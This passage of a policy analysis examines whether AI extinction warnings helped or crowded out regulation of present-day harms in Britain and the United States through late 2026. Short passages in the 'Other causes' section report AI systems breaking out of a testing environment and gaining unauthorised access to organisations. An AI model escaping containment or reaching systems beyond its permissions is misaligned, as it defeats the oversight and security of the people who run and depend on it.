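The Online Safety Act became law on the day of that speech. It requires online platforms to deal with illegal content and makes it a crime to share sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. Its passage shows that the government could finish a large law on present-day harms while preparing a summit on frontier AI. It does not show how the extinction warnings affected new proposals, because Parliament had done most of the work on the Act before those warnings.

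### The critics of Bletchley

In an open letter to Sunak published on 30 October 2023, more than 100 organisations and individuals called the summit a missed opportunity and a closed event, too concerned with speculation about remote "existential risks". They said it had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI, such as people who lose their jobs because of an algorithm. The Trades Union Congress, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group coordinated the letter.

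The complaint about the guest list was largely fair. A few critics of the industry attended, including the AI Now Institute, but governments, companies and technical researchers dominated the meeting. The letter is weaker evidence that the summit deprived workers of new legal protection, because the government had already decided in March not to provide any. Privacy International (2025) traces the neglect back further, telling a parliamentary inquiry that the government had missed chances to regulate the use of AI "for nearly a decade".

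### What the institute and the regulators received

In February 2024, the government announced £10 million, a tenth of the taskforce's starting budget, to help existing regulators develop research and tools for AI. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026) counts at least 13 British regulators with responsibilities for AI, so an equal split would have given each about £770,000. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called the £10 million clearly insufficient.

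The institute's budget later settled at about £66 million a year. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, whose duties include enforcing the law against discriminatory hiring, had a total budget of about £17 million a year for most of the past decade. A witness told Parliament's human rights committee in October 2025 that regulators were "not well resourced or empowered to address AI", according to the transcript.

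These sums aren't strictly comparable, because regulators can also spend their ordinary budgets on AI, and the institute needs expensive engineers and computing power. The gap also doesn't prove that the institute took money from regulators. Given the taskforce's original purpose, that money would more likely have gone to supporting British AI models. The institute is more likely to have deprived the regulators of engineers than of money.

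### How bias left the institute's remit

When the government launched the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, it said the institute would examine everything from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. On 14 February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle also announced a team on criminal uses of AI, including fraud and child abuse images, so some present-day harms received more attention even though bias received less.

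Ministers put bias on the list in 2023, when they talked about extinction most, and took it off during a lull in such talk. This timing suggests that the extinction narrative did not cause the removal. A month earlier, Keir Starmer's Labour government had adopted a plan to speed up the use of AI for economic growth. Three days before the change, Vice President JD Vance had attacked heavy regulation and "ideological bias" in AI in a speech in Paris. Ministers wanted good relations with Washington, and a security institute was easier to defend there than one that tested for discrimination. The new name also dropped "safety", the word that people who fear extinction use for their own work.

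The extinction narrative may still have made the decision easier. Kyle justified the narrower remit by citing the seriousness of the risks it still covered, and officials had become used to ranking AI's dangers by severity during the 2023 debate. The institute also kept its research on loss of control. But unlike the extinction narrative, the security and growth agenda explains both the timing of the decision and the institute's new name.

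The change took no legal rights from job applicants, because the institute never had any power over employers. But regulators lost a possible source of technical help on discrimination, and that help now has to come from elsewhere. In February 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that existing law applied to AI and that the institute complemented the regulators (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, transcript, 2026).

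### What each summit called the problem

Governments met again in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and each declaration described the problem differently.

| Summit | Main concerns in the declaration | Signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Possible "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier models, with bias and privacy also mentioned | 28 countries, including Britain, the United States and China, and the European Union |
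| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, together with innovation and inclusion | Ten countries, including Britain and the United States, and the European Union |
| Paris, February 2025 | Unequal access to AI, concentrated markets, and effects on jobs and the environment | About 60 countries, including China, but not Britain or the United States |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Unequal access to AI's tools and benefits | More than 80 countries, including Britain, the United States and China |

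Britain had earlier hosted international talks on catastrophic AI risks. In Paris, it refused to sign a declaration that was mostly about fairness and access, saying the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't adequately address national security. Three days later, it removed bias from its AI institute's remit.

The summit series also allows a rough test of whether talk of catastrophe crowded out jobs and inequality. If it did, governments should have done more about them once that talk receded. The Paris and New Delhi declarations gave these subjects more space, but neither created a binding rule on them, and much of the attention in Paris went to investment. The most specific promises, also voluntary, came from Seoul, where 16 companies agreed to publish plans for managing severe risks and to hold back a model if they couldn't reduce such risks enough.

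### The bill that did not come

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, and a ban on creating sexual deepfakes. Parliament made creating such images a crime in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, but the bill on powerful models never appeared. This is the opposite of what we would expect if concern about far-future AI had crowded out action on present-day harms. The same Act also weakened one protection against present-day harms by loosening limits on decisions made entirely by software, mainly to help business.

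The frontier bill might have been narrow. According to UK Parliament, a witness said in October 2025 that the government had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's". The witness expected it to provide no meaningful way to manage systems such as ChatGPT. Such a bill would have left out most of what the civil-society groups wanted, but ministers never introduced it, so it took up little of Parliament's time.

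### Two committees in the autumn of 2026

On 14 September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses, called for an AI bill in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). It had heard about sexual deepfakes, prisoner-profiling software that disproportionately affects ethnic minorities, face recognition in public places, and systems that flag workers for discipline without good cause. The committee wanted a single regulator with power to punish companies, a ban on the most dangerous uses, and prior approval for some other uses. Its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) adds that regulators can't test AI systems before release or block them, and that developers deal with the AI Security Institute voluntarily.

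The report appeared within a week of Jacob Coxon's warning, but the committee had started the inquiry in July 2025 and finished taking evidence before he resigned. Older warnings may have helped the inquiry get attention. Alton (2025), in *Joint Committee on Human Rights inquiry into artificial intelligence and human rights*, describes chairing a hearing and quoting Stephen Hawking and Geoffrey Hinton on existential threats to put the inquiry in context. The next witnesses spoke about ordinary human rights, so the two concerns complemented each other at that hearing.

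The new warnings also led the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee to open an inquiry. *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) cites whistleblower testimony, resignations and warnings of extreme risk as the background to the decision. The committee held its first hearing on 13 October and published a report five weeks later, on 18 November, whereas the human rights committee had taken about fourteen months.

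That report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), finds ten gaps in British AI safety policy. The government has no legal right to examine a model and no power to halt deployment, and incident reporting is not compulsory. The committee also found that liability and redress are weak, and it recommended a framework of digital rights alongside the rules for frontier developers. The inquiry began with talk of catastrophe, but some of its proposals could help victims of present-day harms.

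Ministers responded more favourably to the report on frontier safety than to the one on human rights. They answered the human rights committee on 20 November, nearly a week late, and stressed the role of existing regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Before then, rights groups had complained in Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) that the government "systematically overlooks the human rights implications of AI technologies". Twelve days after the frontier safety report was published, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced principles for AI safety. Many of them came from the report, according to the committee's chair, Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

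This contrast is the best evidence for crowding out in Britain. But the answer on human rights repeated the policy of March 2023, so the contrast doesn't show that ministers would have been more generous without the new warnings.

### The Manchester Compact

Burnham gave his statement on 30 November 2026 to the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of Commons committees. He said AI was approaching a point at which it might improve itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office (2026), in *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, sets out the agreement he wants from the G20 group of large economies, which Britain chairs in 2027. Under this "Manchester Compact", governments would agree that:

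- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves beneficial purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham based the warning on a letter from the AI Security Institute (2026), which he quoted to the committee. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems. *Technical primer* (AI Security Institute), published the same day, says that progress towards self-improving AI could slow down as well as speed up. The sociology of expectations would predict that an institute created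 largely because of the warnings of 2023 would become the source of an official warning, but by 2026 the institute had also tested models for three years and had evidence that nobody had in 2023.

The firmest commitments of the day concerned ordinary security, where the danger was more immediate. On Friday 27 November, attackers had hit the Department for Work and Pensions. Burnham told MPs that this was "an attack enabled using AI tools", according to the Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026). He promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would make essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours. The Budget had set aside another £500 million for frontier testing, cyber defence and protecting public services such as schools and hospitals, but did not state how much the institute would receive.

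When asked about a dedicated AI bill, Burnham indicated that common international principles should come first. According to Business Quarter, he aims for agreement on them at the G20 summit in November 2027, though he accepted that governments might have to start on safeguards sooner. A bill is unlikely to become law before 2028 if ministers wait for the summit before introducing it.

There is a reasonable case for that order for frontier models. Most come from the United States and China, and a British rule can't directly control how a company trains a model in California. *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC on 6 December that a law would be "counterproductive" if it made Britain lose access to such models. Yet California and the European Union have both regulated these developers, whose models remain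 on sale there.

The order makes much less sense for the human rights committee's proposals. Parliament doesn't need the G20's agreement to make British employers explain automated dismissals or to decide when British police may scan faces. If ministers treat both subjects as one "AI bill", the domestic part has to wait for a treaty-like agreement.

The government has had other reasons for delay. At the Labour Party conference in late September, Narayan said copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain, so he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes a lawyer, John Buyers, who thought Narayan was overstating the law. A developer who copies material without a licence risks a lawsuit from its owner, but this is not a ban on developing models. Copyright law also does not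 restrict models that a company trains abroad and sells in Britain. On 23 September, days before the conference, Narayan (2026) had written to Byrne that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

The Compact could still produce rules that Britain would not have adopted alone. Britain already chairs an international network of testing bodies that includes the United States and the European Union, as Lord Wood of Anfield told the House of Lords in September 2026. But Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that the plan needs American and Chinese support. At the New Delhi summit, the head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, rejected global governance of AI, so the Compact might end up as another voluntary declaration.

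The warning has led to both action and delay on frontier models. A British bill in 2027 on access to models and incident reports would show that ministers were using the Compact to prepare for legislation. For present-day harms, the policy has so far meant only delay, but the government was already delaying before Burnham took up the warning.

### The British record and the three claims

| | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
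|---|---|---|---|
| Future that ministers invoked | Loss of control and extinction | Growth and national security | AI that improves itself beyond human control |
| What resulted | A testing institute and the Bletchley declaration, neither binding on developers | A narrower remit for the institute and no frontier bill | A proposed compact and a Cabinet committee |
| Present-day harms | Online Safety Act | A ban on creating sexual deepfakes, but looser limits on automated decisions | A promised law on cyberattacks, but no bill on human rights and AI |
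| Other explanations | ChatGPT and a wish for influence after Brexit | Pressure from Washington and slow economic growth | AI-enabled attacks and pressure from committees |

The evidence for crowding out is weak for 2023 and somewhat stronger for 2026. The government had left AI to poorly funded regulators before it took up extinction risk, and the institute dropped its work on bias when growth and security were the priorities. In 2026, however, the prime minister gave time to frontier risk, while the government answered the human rights report by restating old policy. The case would be much stronger if cabinet papers showed that officials had dropped a domestic bill to prepare for the G20.

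Warnings of extinction helped Britain set up an institute more than they helped it regulate AI. Without the warnings of 2023, Britain might have spent the £100 million on its own models and probably would not have hosted a summit on AI safety. The institute gave later governments expertise they could use to write a law, but after three and a half years they have not written one. The institute's testing for bias, which might have helped with ordinary harms, ended in 2025.

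Britain can't have entrenched the largest companies through compliance costs, because it imposed none on frontier developers. The more serious concern is that officials may depend on these companies. Developers decide whether the institute sees a model before release, and Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days before his statement. According to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*, Meta and Microsoft have both praised Britain's approach, which is unsurprising when cooperation is voluntary. In a 2026 letter to Narayan, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, the House of Commons committee chair Chi Onwurah objected that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a lobbying role at Anthropic while still chairing ARIA, a public research funder. The institute somewhat reduces this dependence,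 since Burnham could quote his own experts to MPs instead of relying on what the companies had told him.

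## Washington: preemption and the extinction warnings of September 2026

By early December 2026, members of Congress had written several detailed bills on frontier AI, but Congress had passed none. Congress can override state laws, so a federal law justified by the risk of catastrophe could reduce people's protection from present-day harms. Members had been negotiating over such a law for months when Jacob Coxon's resignation drew their colleagues' attention to the risk of extinction.

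### Executive orders and a failed moratorium

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered both present-day harms and the most powerful models, whose definition mentioned the ability to evade human control through deception. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, and three days later signed an order on American leadership in AI that invoked the AI race.

That summer, Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Supporters argued that a patchwork of state laws would help China. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), the moratorium covered state laws that limited, restricted or regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, but spared laws that made AI easier to adopt. Negotiators shortened it to five years, and in July the Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. The vote understates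 support for the moratorium, because Senator Ted Cruz, its main advocate in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed.

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an order against state AI laws, saying that the country was in a race with adversaries for supremacy. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so this one set up a task force in the Justice Department to sue states, threatened to withhold some broadband funding, and asked officials to draft a federal law overriding state rules. The draft was to spare state rules on child safety, state governments' own purchases and use of AI, and most rules on data centres. It did not have to spare laws against discrimination, and the order criticised Colorado's by name. The exemptions applied only to the proposed law, so the task force could still sue over a child safety law.

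The race narrative was enough to produce both attempts to override the states, the moratorium and the December order. Fear of extinction played no visible part in either.

### Preemption as a trade

The 2025 moratorium would have replaced state AI laws with what Bullock calls "essentially nothing". In 2026 its supporters could offer a federal regime for catastrophic risk in exchange for displacing state rules. Such a trade can remove legal protections against present-day harms even if those harms get as much attention as before.

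Suppose a state has one law on models that could cause a catastrophe and another on software that rejects job applicants. Congress then passes a stronger law on catastrophe that overrides both. People are better protected from a catastrophe, but job applicants have lost their protection, even if every member of Congress cares about hiring.

To blame the extinction narrative for such a loss, a critic has to show both that the federal law displaces rules on present-day harms without replacing them and that the law would have had less support without the fear of catastrophe.

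There is some evidence for the second. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican who had supported the moratorium, spent months looking for a Democratic partner before Lori Trahan agreed to work with him. She said the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model persuaded her. She feared serious harm from frontier AI, but a much narrower harm than extinction.

### What each text would displace

| Text | State rules it would displace | Duration |
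|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Most laws restricting AI models, AI systems or automated decisions | Ten years, later five |
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models | Three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents | No end date |
| Senate draft, reported in September 2026 | State AI laws, in a scope not yet published | Not published |
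| November 2026 revisions and SAFE AI Act outline | Not rules stronger than the federal ones | Not specified |

#### The June draft

*The Great American AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) uses the race narrative, rather than fear of catastrophe, to justify blocking state laws. The draft's preemption section calls AI development a matter of "national economic significance and international competitiveness". Fear of catastrophe justified the draft's new federal duties.

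The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) sorts the affected state laws into two groups. It describes California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as laws that the draft would "federalize", by putting similar duties into federal law and letting state attorneys general enforce them. It lists two other California laws as preempted:

- AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data. The draft has transparency duties only for frontier developers, so smaller ones would no longer have to publish anything.
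- Part of SB 942, which makes AI companies with more than a million monthly users watermark the images, audio and video that their systems generate. In its place, a federal agency would write voluntary standards.

Watermarks can help people recognise deepfakes, so by its sponsor's own account, the draft would have replaced a binding rule against a present-day harm with a voluntary one.

Bullock expects courts to go further. The draft protects state laws on what happens after a model's release, but judges tend to look at what a law makes companies do, whatever it claims to regulate. He cites a case in which federal law stopped states from regulating how slaughterhouses operated, so California banned the sale of certain meat instead. The Supreme Court struck down the ban because it had the same effect as regulating the slaughterhouses directly. Similarly, a state law might regulate how companies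 offer chatbots to children but be impossible to obey without retraining the model. Bullock is unsure whether such laws, including Idaho's on conversational AI, would survive.

He is more confident that the draft would displace three other sets of rules, all on present-day harms:

- a Texas law that forbids developing AI to make child abuse material or illegal deepfakes
- the law that replaced Colorado's discrimination law
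- some of California's privacy regulations on automated decisions

Trahan's office, by contrast, says the draft would preserve civil rights law, privacy law and laws on child abuse material, among others. The draft plainly spares general laws, so both accounts can be right about those and still conflict over laws written specifically for AI developers.

Companies would have had up to a year to arrange their first federally required audit, and both the audits and the block on state laws would have expired three years after enactment. States could therefore have lost their powers for three years in return for about two years of audits.

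#### Who objected

Several organisations of people who fear extinction from AI opposed the June draft's preemption clause, which suggests they were unwilling to sacrifice rules on present-day harms. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who praised the draft's attention to loss of control but objected that state laws did "far more for Americans" on child safety and consumer protection. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, another group that campaigns on AI safety, called preemption a "generational mistake".

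These groups also had a selfish reason to object, since the draft would have displaced the frontier laws they had supported. But Steinhauser used present-day harms as his example, which he would have had no reason to do if he thought they were a distraction.

Other opponents of preemption used fear of catastrophe to defend the states. Gizmodo reports that in surveys by the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of large technology companies, 56 per cent of respondents in Obernolte's district opposed his "efforts to weaken California's AI laws governing catastrophic risk", and 63 per cent in Trahan's took a similar view. The word "weaken" invites a negative answer, so the percentages are poor evidence of public opinion, but the surveys do suggest that people on both sides of the preemption debate can use talk of catastrophe.

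#### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill in July, *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage that risk, and incident reports. States could still enforce general laws, regulate businesses that use AI, protect children from AI, and set rules for their own agencies. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the preemption clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

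The clause would probably leave SB 53's whistleblower protections in place, because they aren't among the three subjects. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations of the new federal rules.

The narrower clause won over at least one critic, the consumer and digital rights group Public Knowledge. According to a statement from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, the group now supports the bill because states would keep their authority over child safety, privacy and consumer protection. This is close to what Bullock calls one-to-one preemption, in which a federal rule on catastrophe displaces only state rules on catastrophe. On that basis, the bill would crowd out little state regulation of other harms.

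The clause on incident reports, however, is wider than the other two. It covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", including a failure of a safety measure, and does not clearly limit these to catastrophes. If a state required developers to report every case in which a chatbot's safeguards failed and an adult user came to harm, a developer could argue that the FRONTIER Act barred the rule. The exception for children wouldn't apply, and neither would the exception for general laws, because the rule would be aimed at developers. Adding a few words to the clause would fix this.

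Narrowing the bill also removed a proposed federal protection for workers. The June draft would have required 60 days' notice of mass layoffs in which AI was a substantial factor, with an estimate of how many of the job losses were due to AI. The FRONTIER Act has no such section, though workers kept their state protections.

The bill gives legal weight to promises about AI as well as warnings. Outside assessors would judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as a level outweighed by the model's "anticipated benefits". A company could therefore cite an expected cure for cancer to justify a larger risk, much as severe experiments on primates were once justified by hopes for future patients.

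#### The Senate draft and the November texts

Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a stronger bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophe. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in court. The draft would also override state AI laws, but its text had not been published, so nobody outside the talks could tell whether it resembled the moratorium or the FRONTIER Act.

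In November, revisions to the federal proposals and the outline of a SAFE AI Act preserved stronger state laws. These would set a federal floor, whereas the June draft would have set a ceiling. If federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident, for example, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline. A floor removes most of the risk that a law on catastrophe will cancel protections against present-day harms, but supporters of preemption would lose most of what they wanted from the bargain.

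### The week of 8 September

Coxon's resignation comes close to an experiment because it happened on a known day, when several proposals were already in writing. Stalled bills should have moved after 8 September if such warnings open the way to regulation, and leaders should have put present-day harms aside if the warnings crowd them out. But there is no comparison case in which Congress did not receive the warning, and other things were happening at the same time. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* notes that Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders had given their own warnings only days earlier.

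Coxon posted on 8 September and denied that his warning was a marketing stunt. His former colleagues Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks backed him, and Marks wrote that extinction or something similarly bad "could happen in the next few years".

Most members of Congress who then called for action were Democrats, as Solender reported, but Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, asked for a special session on AI. Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) quotes Democratic Senator Mark Kelly as saying Washington "needs to wake up" and reports that Cruz pointed to legislation on catastrophic risks. Trump said on the Thursday that he had no such concerns. One senior House Democrat told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who make extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility.

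Members put forward several measures:

- Ted Lieu, a Democrat, promoted a bill he had written with the Republican Nathaniel Moran, under which developers would have to build a "kill switch" that a person could use to shut an AI system down. Moran himself urged caution that week, writing that "we need AI to flourish".
- Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar promised a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and to pause other advanced AI.
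- George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, had a bill to make a federal agency monitor how companies use AI to develop better AI.
- Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, proposed a select committee on AI with members from both parties.

House leaders took up none of these proposals. The House had four meeting days left before the elections, and Speaker Mike Johnson used some of that time for a bill on data centres. He gave no sign of planning a broader AI bill.

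This is some evidence against crowding out. In the week when members talked most about extinction, the AI bill that Speaker Johnson scheduled was about data centres, which already exist. But it is weak evidence about how seriously he took the warning, because four days is too little time to pass a complicated law, and he may have chosen the bill before Coxon resigned.

The Senate had already put a present-day harm first that summer, when Cruz cancelled a committee meeting on AI legislation before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. In September he said his committee might hold one after all. If the warning influenced him, it helped revive work he had set aside for child safety.

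### When Sanders unveiled the ban

Sources disagree about when Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill. *'A gamble with our lives'* (Hajdari, 2026) dates the unveiling to 3 September, five days before Coxon's post. But on 11 September Solender quoted Sanders as saying the two would introduce the bill "soon", and *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reported the unveiling on the day it happened, 23 September.

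The later date is almost certainly right. Barrett's report was written at the time, and Sanders had no reason to promise a bill he had already unveiled. Hajdari's article also says that the European Union's rules for high-risk AI took effect in August 2026, although the Union had postponed them. The "3" may be a slip for "23".

Sanders unveiled the bill after Coxon's post, not before it on 3 September, so the post may have affected the bill's timing and the attention it received. The post probably did not give Sanders the idea, since within three days he was already describing the bill's main terms. The bill would permanently ban the development of superintelligence, pause other advanced AI until a new regulator set safety rules, and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years.

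### The midterms and the select committee

Many Democrats planned to take up AI in 2027, when they hoped to control Congress, and in November they won both chambers. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, notes that AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign, so the new majority has little claim to a voter mandate to prevent extinction.

Their majority isn't enough to pass a law alone. Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that an AI law would have to survive a possible veto from a president who prefers light regulation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Trump has wanted to displace state AI laws since at least 2025, so he could demand preemption in exchange for signing a law on catastrophe. The trade offered in the June draft could therefore return in 2027, even though the November texts moved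 away from it.

Democrats also have to decide who would write the law. Gallego had proposed a select committee, and Lieu had privately suggested one to the House Democratic leadership. The idea was popular, but some members disliked it because the panel could take subjects away from existing committees. In September, Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, had not decided whether to pursue it if his party won. The party has since won, and its new majority takes over in January.

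A select committee could reduce crowding out or make it worse. It would add hearing days and staff, so time spent on rogue models would no longer have to come from the committees that deal with jobs or civil rights. But the senior Democrat who doubted Coxon liked the idea because the panel would spare other committees' staff from studying AI at length. If other committees reasoned the same way, the people who write employment law would know less about hiring software. The effect would depend largely on whether the new panel covered ordinary harms as well as catastrophe, and whether it could send bills to the House floor, which select committees often can't do.

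### What became law

| Measure | Main subject | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order of October 2023 | Ordinary harms and powerful models | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Take It Down Act, May 2025 | Sexual images published without consent, including deepfakes | Law |
| Executive order of December 2025 | Displacing state AI laws | Signed, but could not itself repeal them |
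| Executive order of June 2026 | Federal reviews of frontier models before release | Signed, but voluntary for companies |
| FRONTIER Act | Catastrophic risk | Proposed |
| Kill-switch bill | Loss of control | Proposed |
| Ban on superintelligence | Extinction | Proposed |

The Take It Down Act also requires online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's request. The bill dated from 2024, had sponsors in both parties and got strong support from the president's wife, Melania Trump. Those facts explain its success better than the lull in extinction talk during which Congress passed it, although the timing fits the idea that extinction talk had been an obstacle.

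The executive branch took the most forceful federal action of 2026 without needing a new law. On 12 June the Commerce Department, worried about hacking, used export controls to stop Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its Fable 5 model. According to Bullock, this in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public altogether. The proposed FRONTIER Act would restrain officials as well as companies. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but only with written reasons, a time limit and a right to a hearing. Nobody else in the federal government could restrict a model on that ground.

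### Other causes

Incidents and new capabilities explain the federal bills better than Coxon's warning does, since most of the detailed work preceded the warning. Anthropic announced Mythos in April, and Trahan and Obernolte published their draft in June. The FRONTIER Act was before two House committees by 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). When the bill was introduced, Republican co-sponsor Erin Houchin said in a statement from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week.

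The incidents also made Coxon's warning more credible, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Besides the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations by September. The warning may have given people an occasion to discuss the evidence from these incidents.

Cyberattacks gave members a reason to support testing without believing that AI might cause extinction. The June draft would have extended a law, unrelated to rogue AI, that lets companies share information about attacks. Worry about jobs explains the draft's section on layoffs. The data-centre bill was more likely a response to electricity prices than to fear of extinction, since people near a data centre can blame it for what they pay each month. Each of these concerns had support among voters and did not depend on a story about human extinction.

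Congressman Jay Obernolte promised several futures in one sentence of a statement from his office, saying the FRONTIER Act would protect Americans from catastrophic risk, give developers clear rules and keep the country "the global leader in AI". A member could have voted for the bill with any of these in mind, and the voting record wouldn't show which.

### Who gained from the federal bills

OpenAI published its plan for federal regulation on 2 June, two days before Obernolte and Trahan released their draft. Altman met congressional leaders that week. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes OpenAI's proposal as "reverse federalism", in which Congress copies recent and pending state laws into federal law.

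A company that already complies with SB 53 would lose little from a federal law that copied it, and would gain if that law stopped states from passing stricter ones later. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) found that the strictest state proposals had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. A federal ceiling at that level would protect both the leading developers and their smaller rivals from tougher rules, so it looks more like what Carpenter calls corrosive capture than a barrier to competition.

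The FRONTIER Act's duties also rise with a company's size. Continuous assessment by a licensed outside organisation applies only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A challenger with $1 billion in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending would need a yearly compliance audit but not continuous assessment. This makes the jump in costs for mid-sized companies smaller than in the June draft, which required outside assessment once annual revenue passed $500 million. A well-funded laboratory without revenue would avoid outside assessment under either version.

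Both House texts also keep the threshold of 10^26 operations, which most of the Claude models released in 2026 did not reach. Under the FRONTIER Act, an official could raise that threshold by regulation, but the published summary mentions no power to lower it. Developers that use computation efficiently could then have fewer federal duties even as their models improved, and states would have less freedom to impose duties of their own.

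Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in value in the days after the midterms, according to Smith. This suggests that investors did not expect tougher regulation to protect the largest companies, since that expectation should have raised those companies' share prices. But the election also affected taxes, data centres and much else. The shares that fell also included those of Apple and Nvidia, whereas the companies most often accused of using fear to win favourable rules are Anthropic and OpenAI.

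### Verdict on the three claims

People in Washington invoked different futures for different proposals. Supporters of the moratorium and the December order invoked a race with China, Trahan invoked dangerous hacking ability, and Coxon and Sanders invoked the end of humanity. The only new federal rule aimed at frontier models in general set up voluntary reviews, although the Commerce Department acted against one model. On present-day harms, Congress outlawed the publication of sexual deepfakes in 2025 and left most other rules to the states. Concerns about incidents, cyberattacks, jobs and electricity bills can explain most of what members did, even without fears of extinction.

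There is little sign that extinction talk drew Congress's attention away from present-day harms. Child safety displaced the Senate's work on AI that summer, and the House leadership spent its time in September on data centres. Crowding out through preemption is a more serious possibility. The June draft would have given up a binding rule on watermarks, and perhaps rules on automated decisions and child abuse material, in a bargain that fear of dangerous AI had made possible. But its sponsors narrowed it within two months, as some of the people most worried about catastrophe had demanded, and it never passed. If Trump makes broad preemption his condition for a law in 2027, and Democrats accept it because they fear a catastrophe, the critics will have been right that extinction talk crowds out action on present-day harms.

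The September warnings only partly support the claim that extinction talk enables regulation. They led to calls for action, more attention for existing bills and a more prominent debate about a select committee, but three months later they had not led to a law. This was partly because little time remained before the election, but more because Republican leaders were not interested. The warnings may still matter in 2027, since members now have detailed bills they can pass.

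The FRONTIER Act would place its heaviest duties on the largest companies, so it seems an unlikely way for them to entrench themselves against rivals. The leading developers stand to gain more from a federal ceiling that stops states from setting stricter rules. That gain doesn't depend on fear of extinction, because the industry was already asking for relief from state laws when the government was still talking mainly about the AI race.
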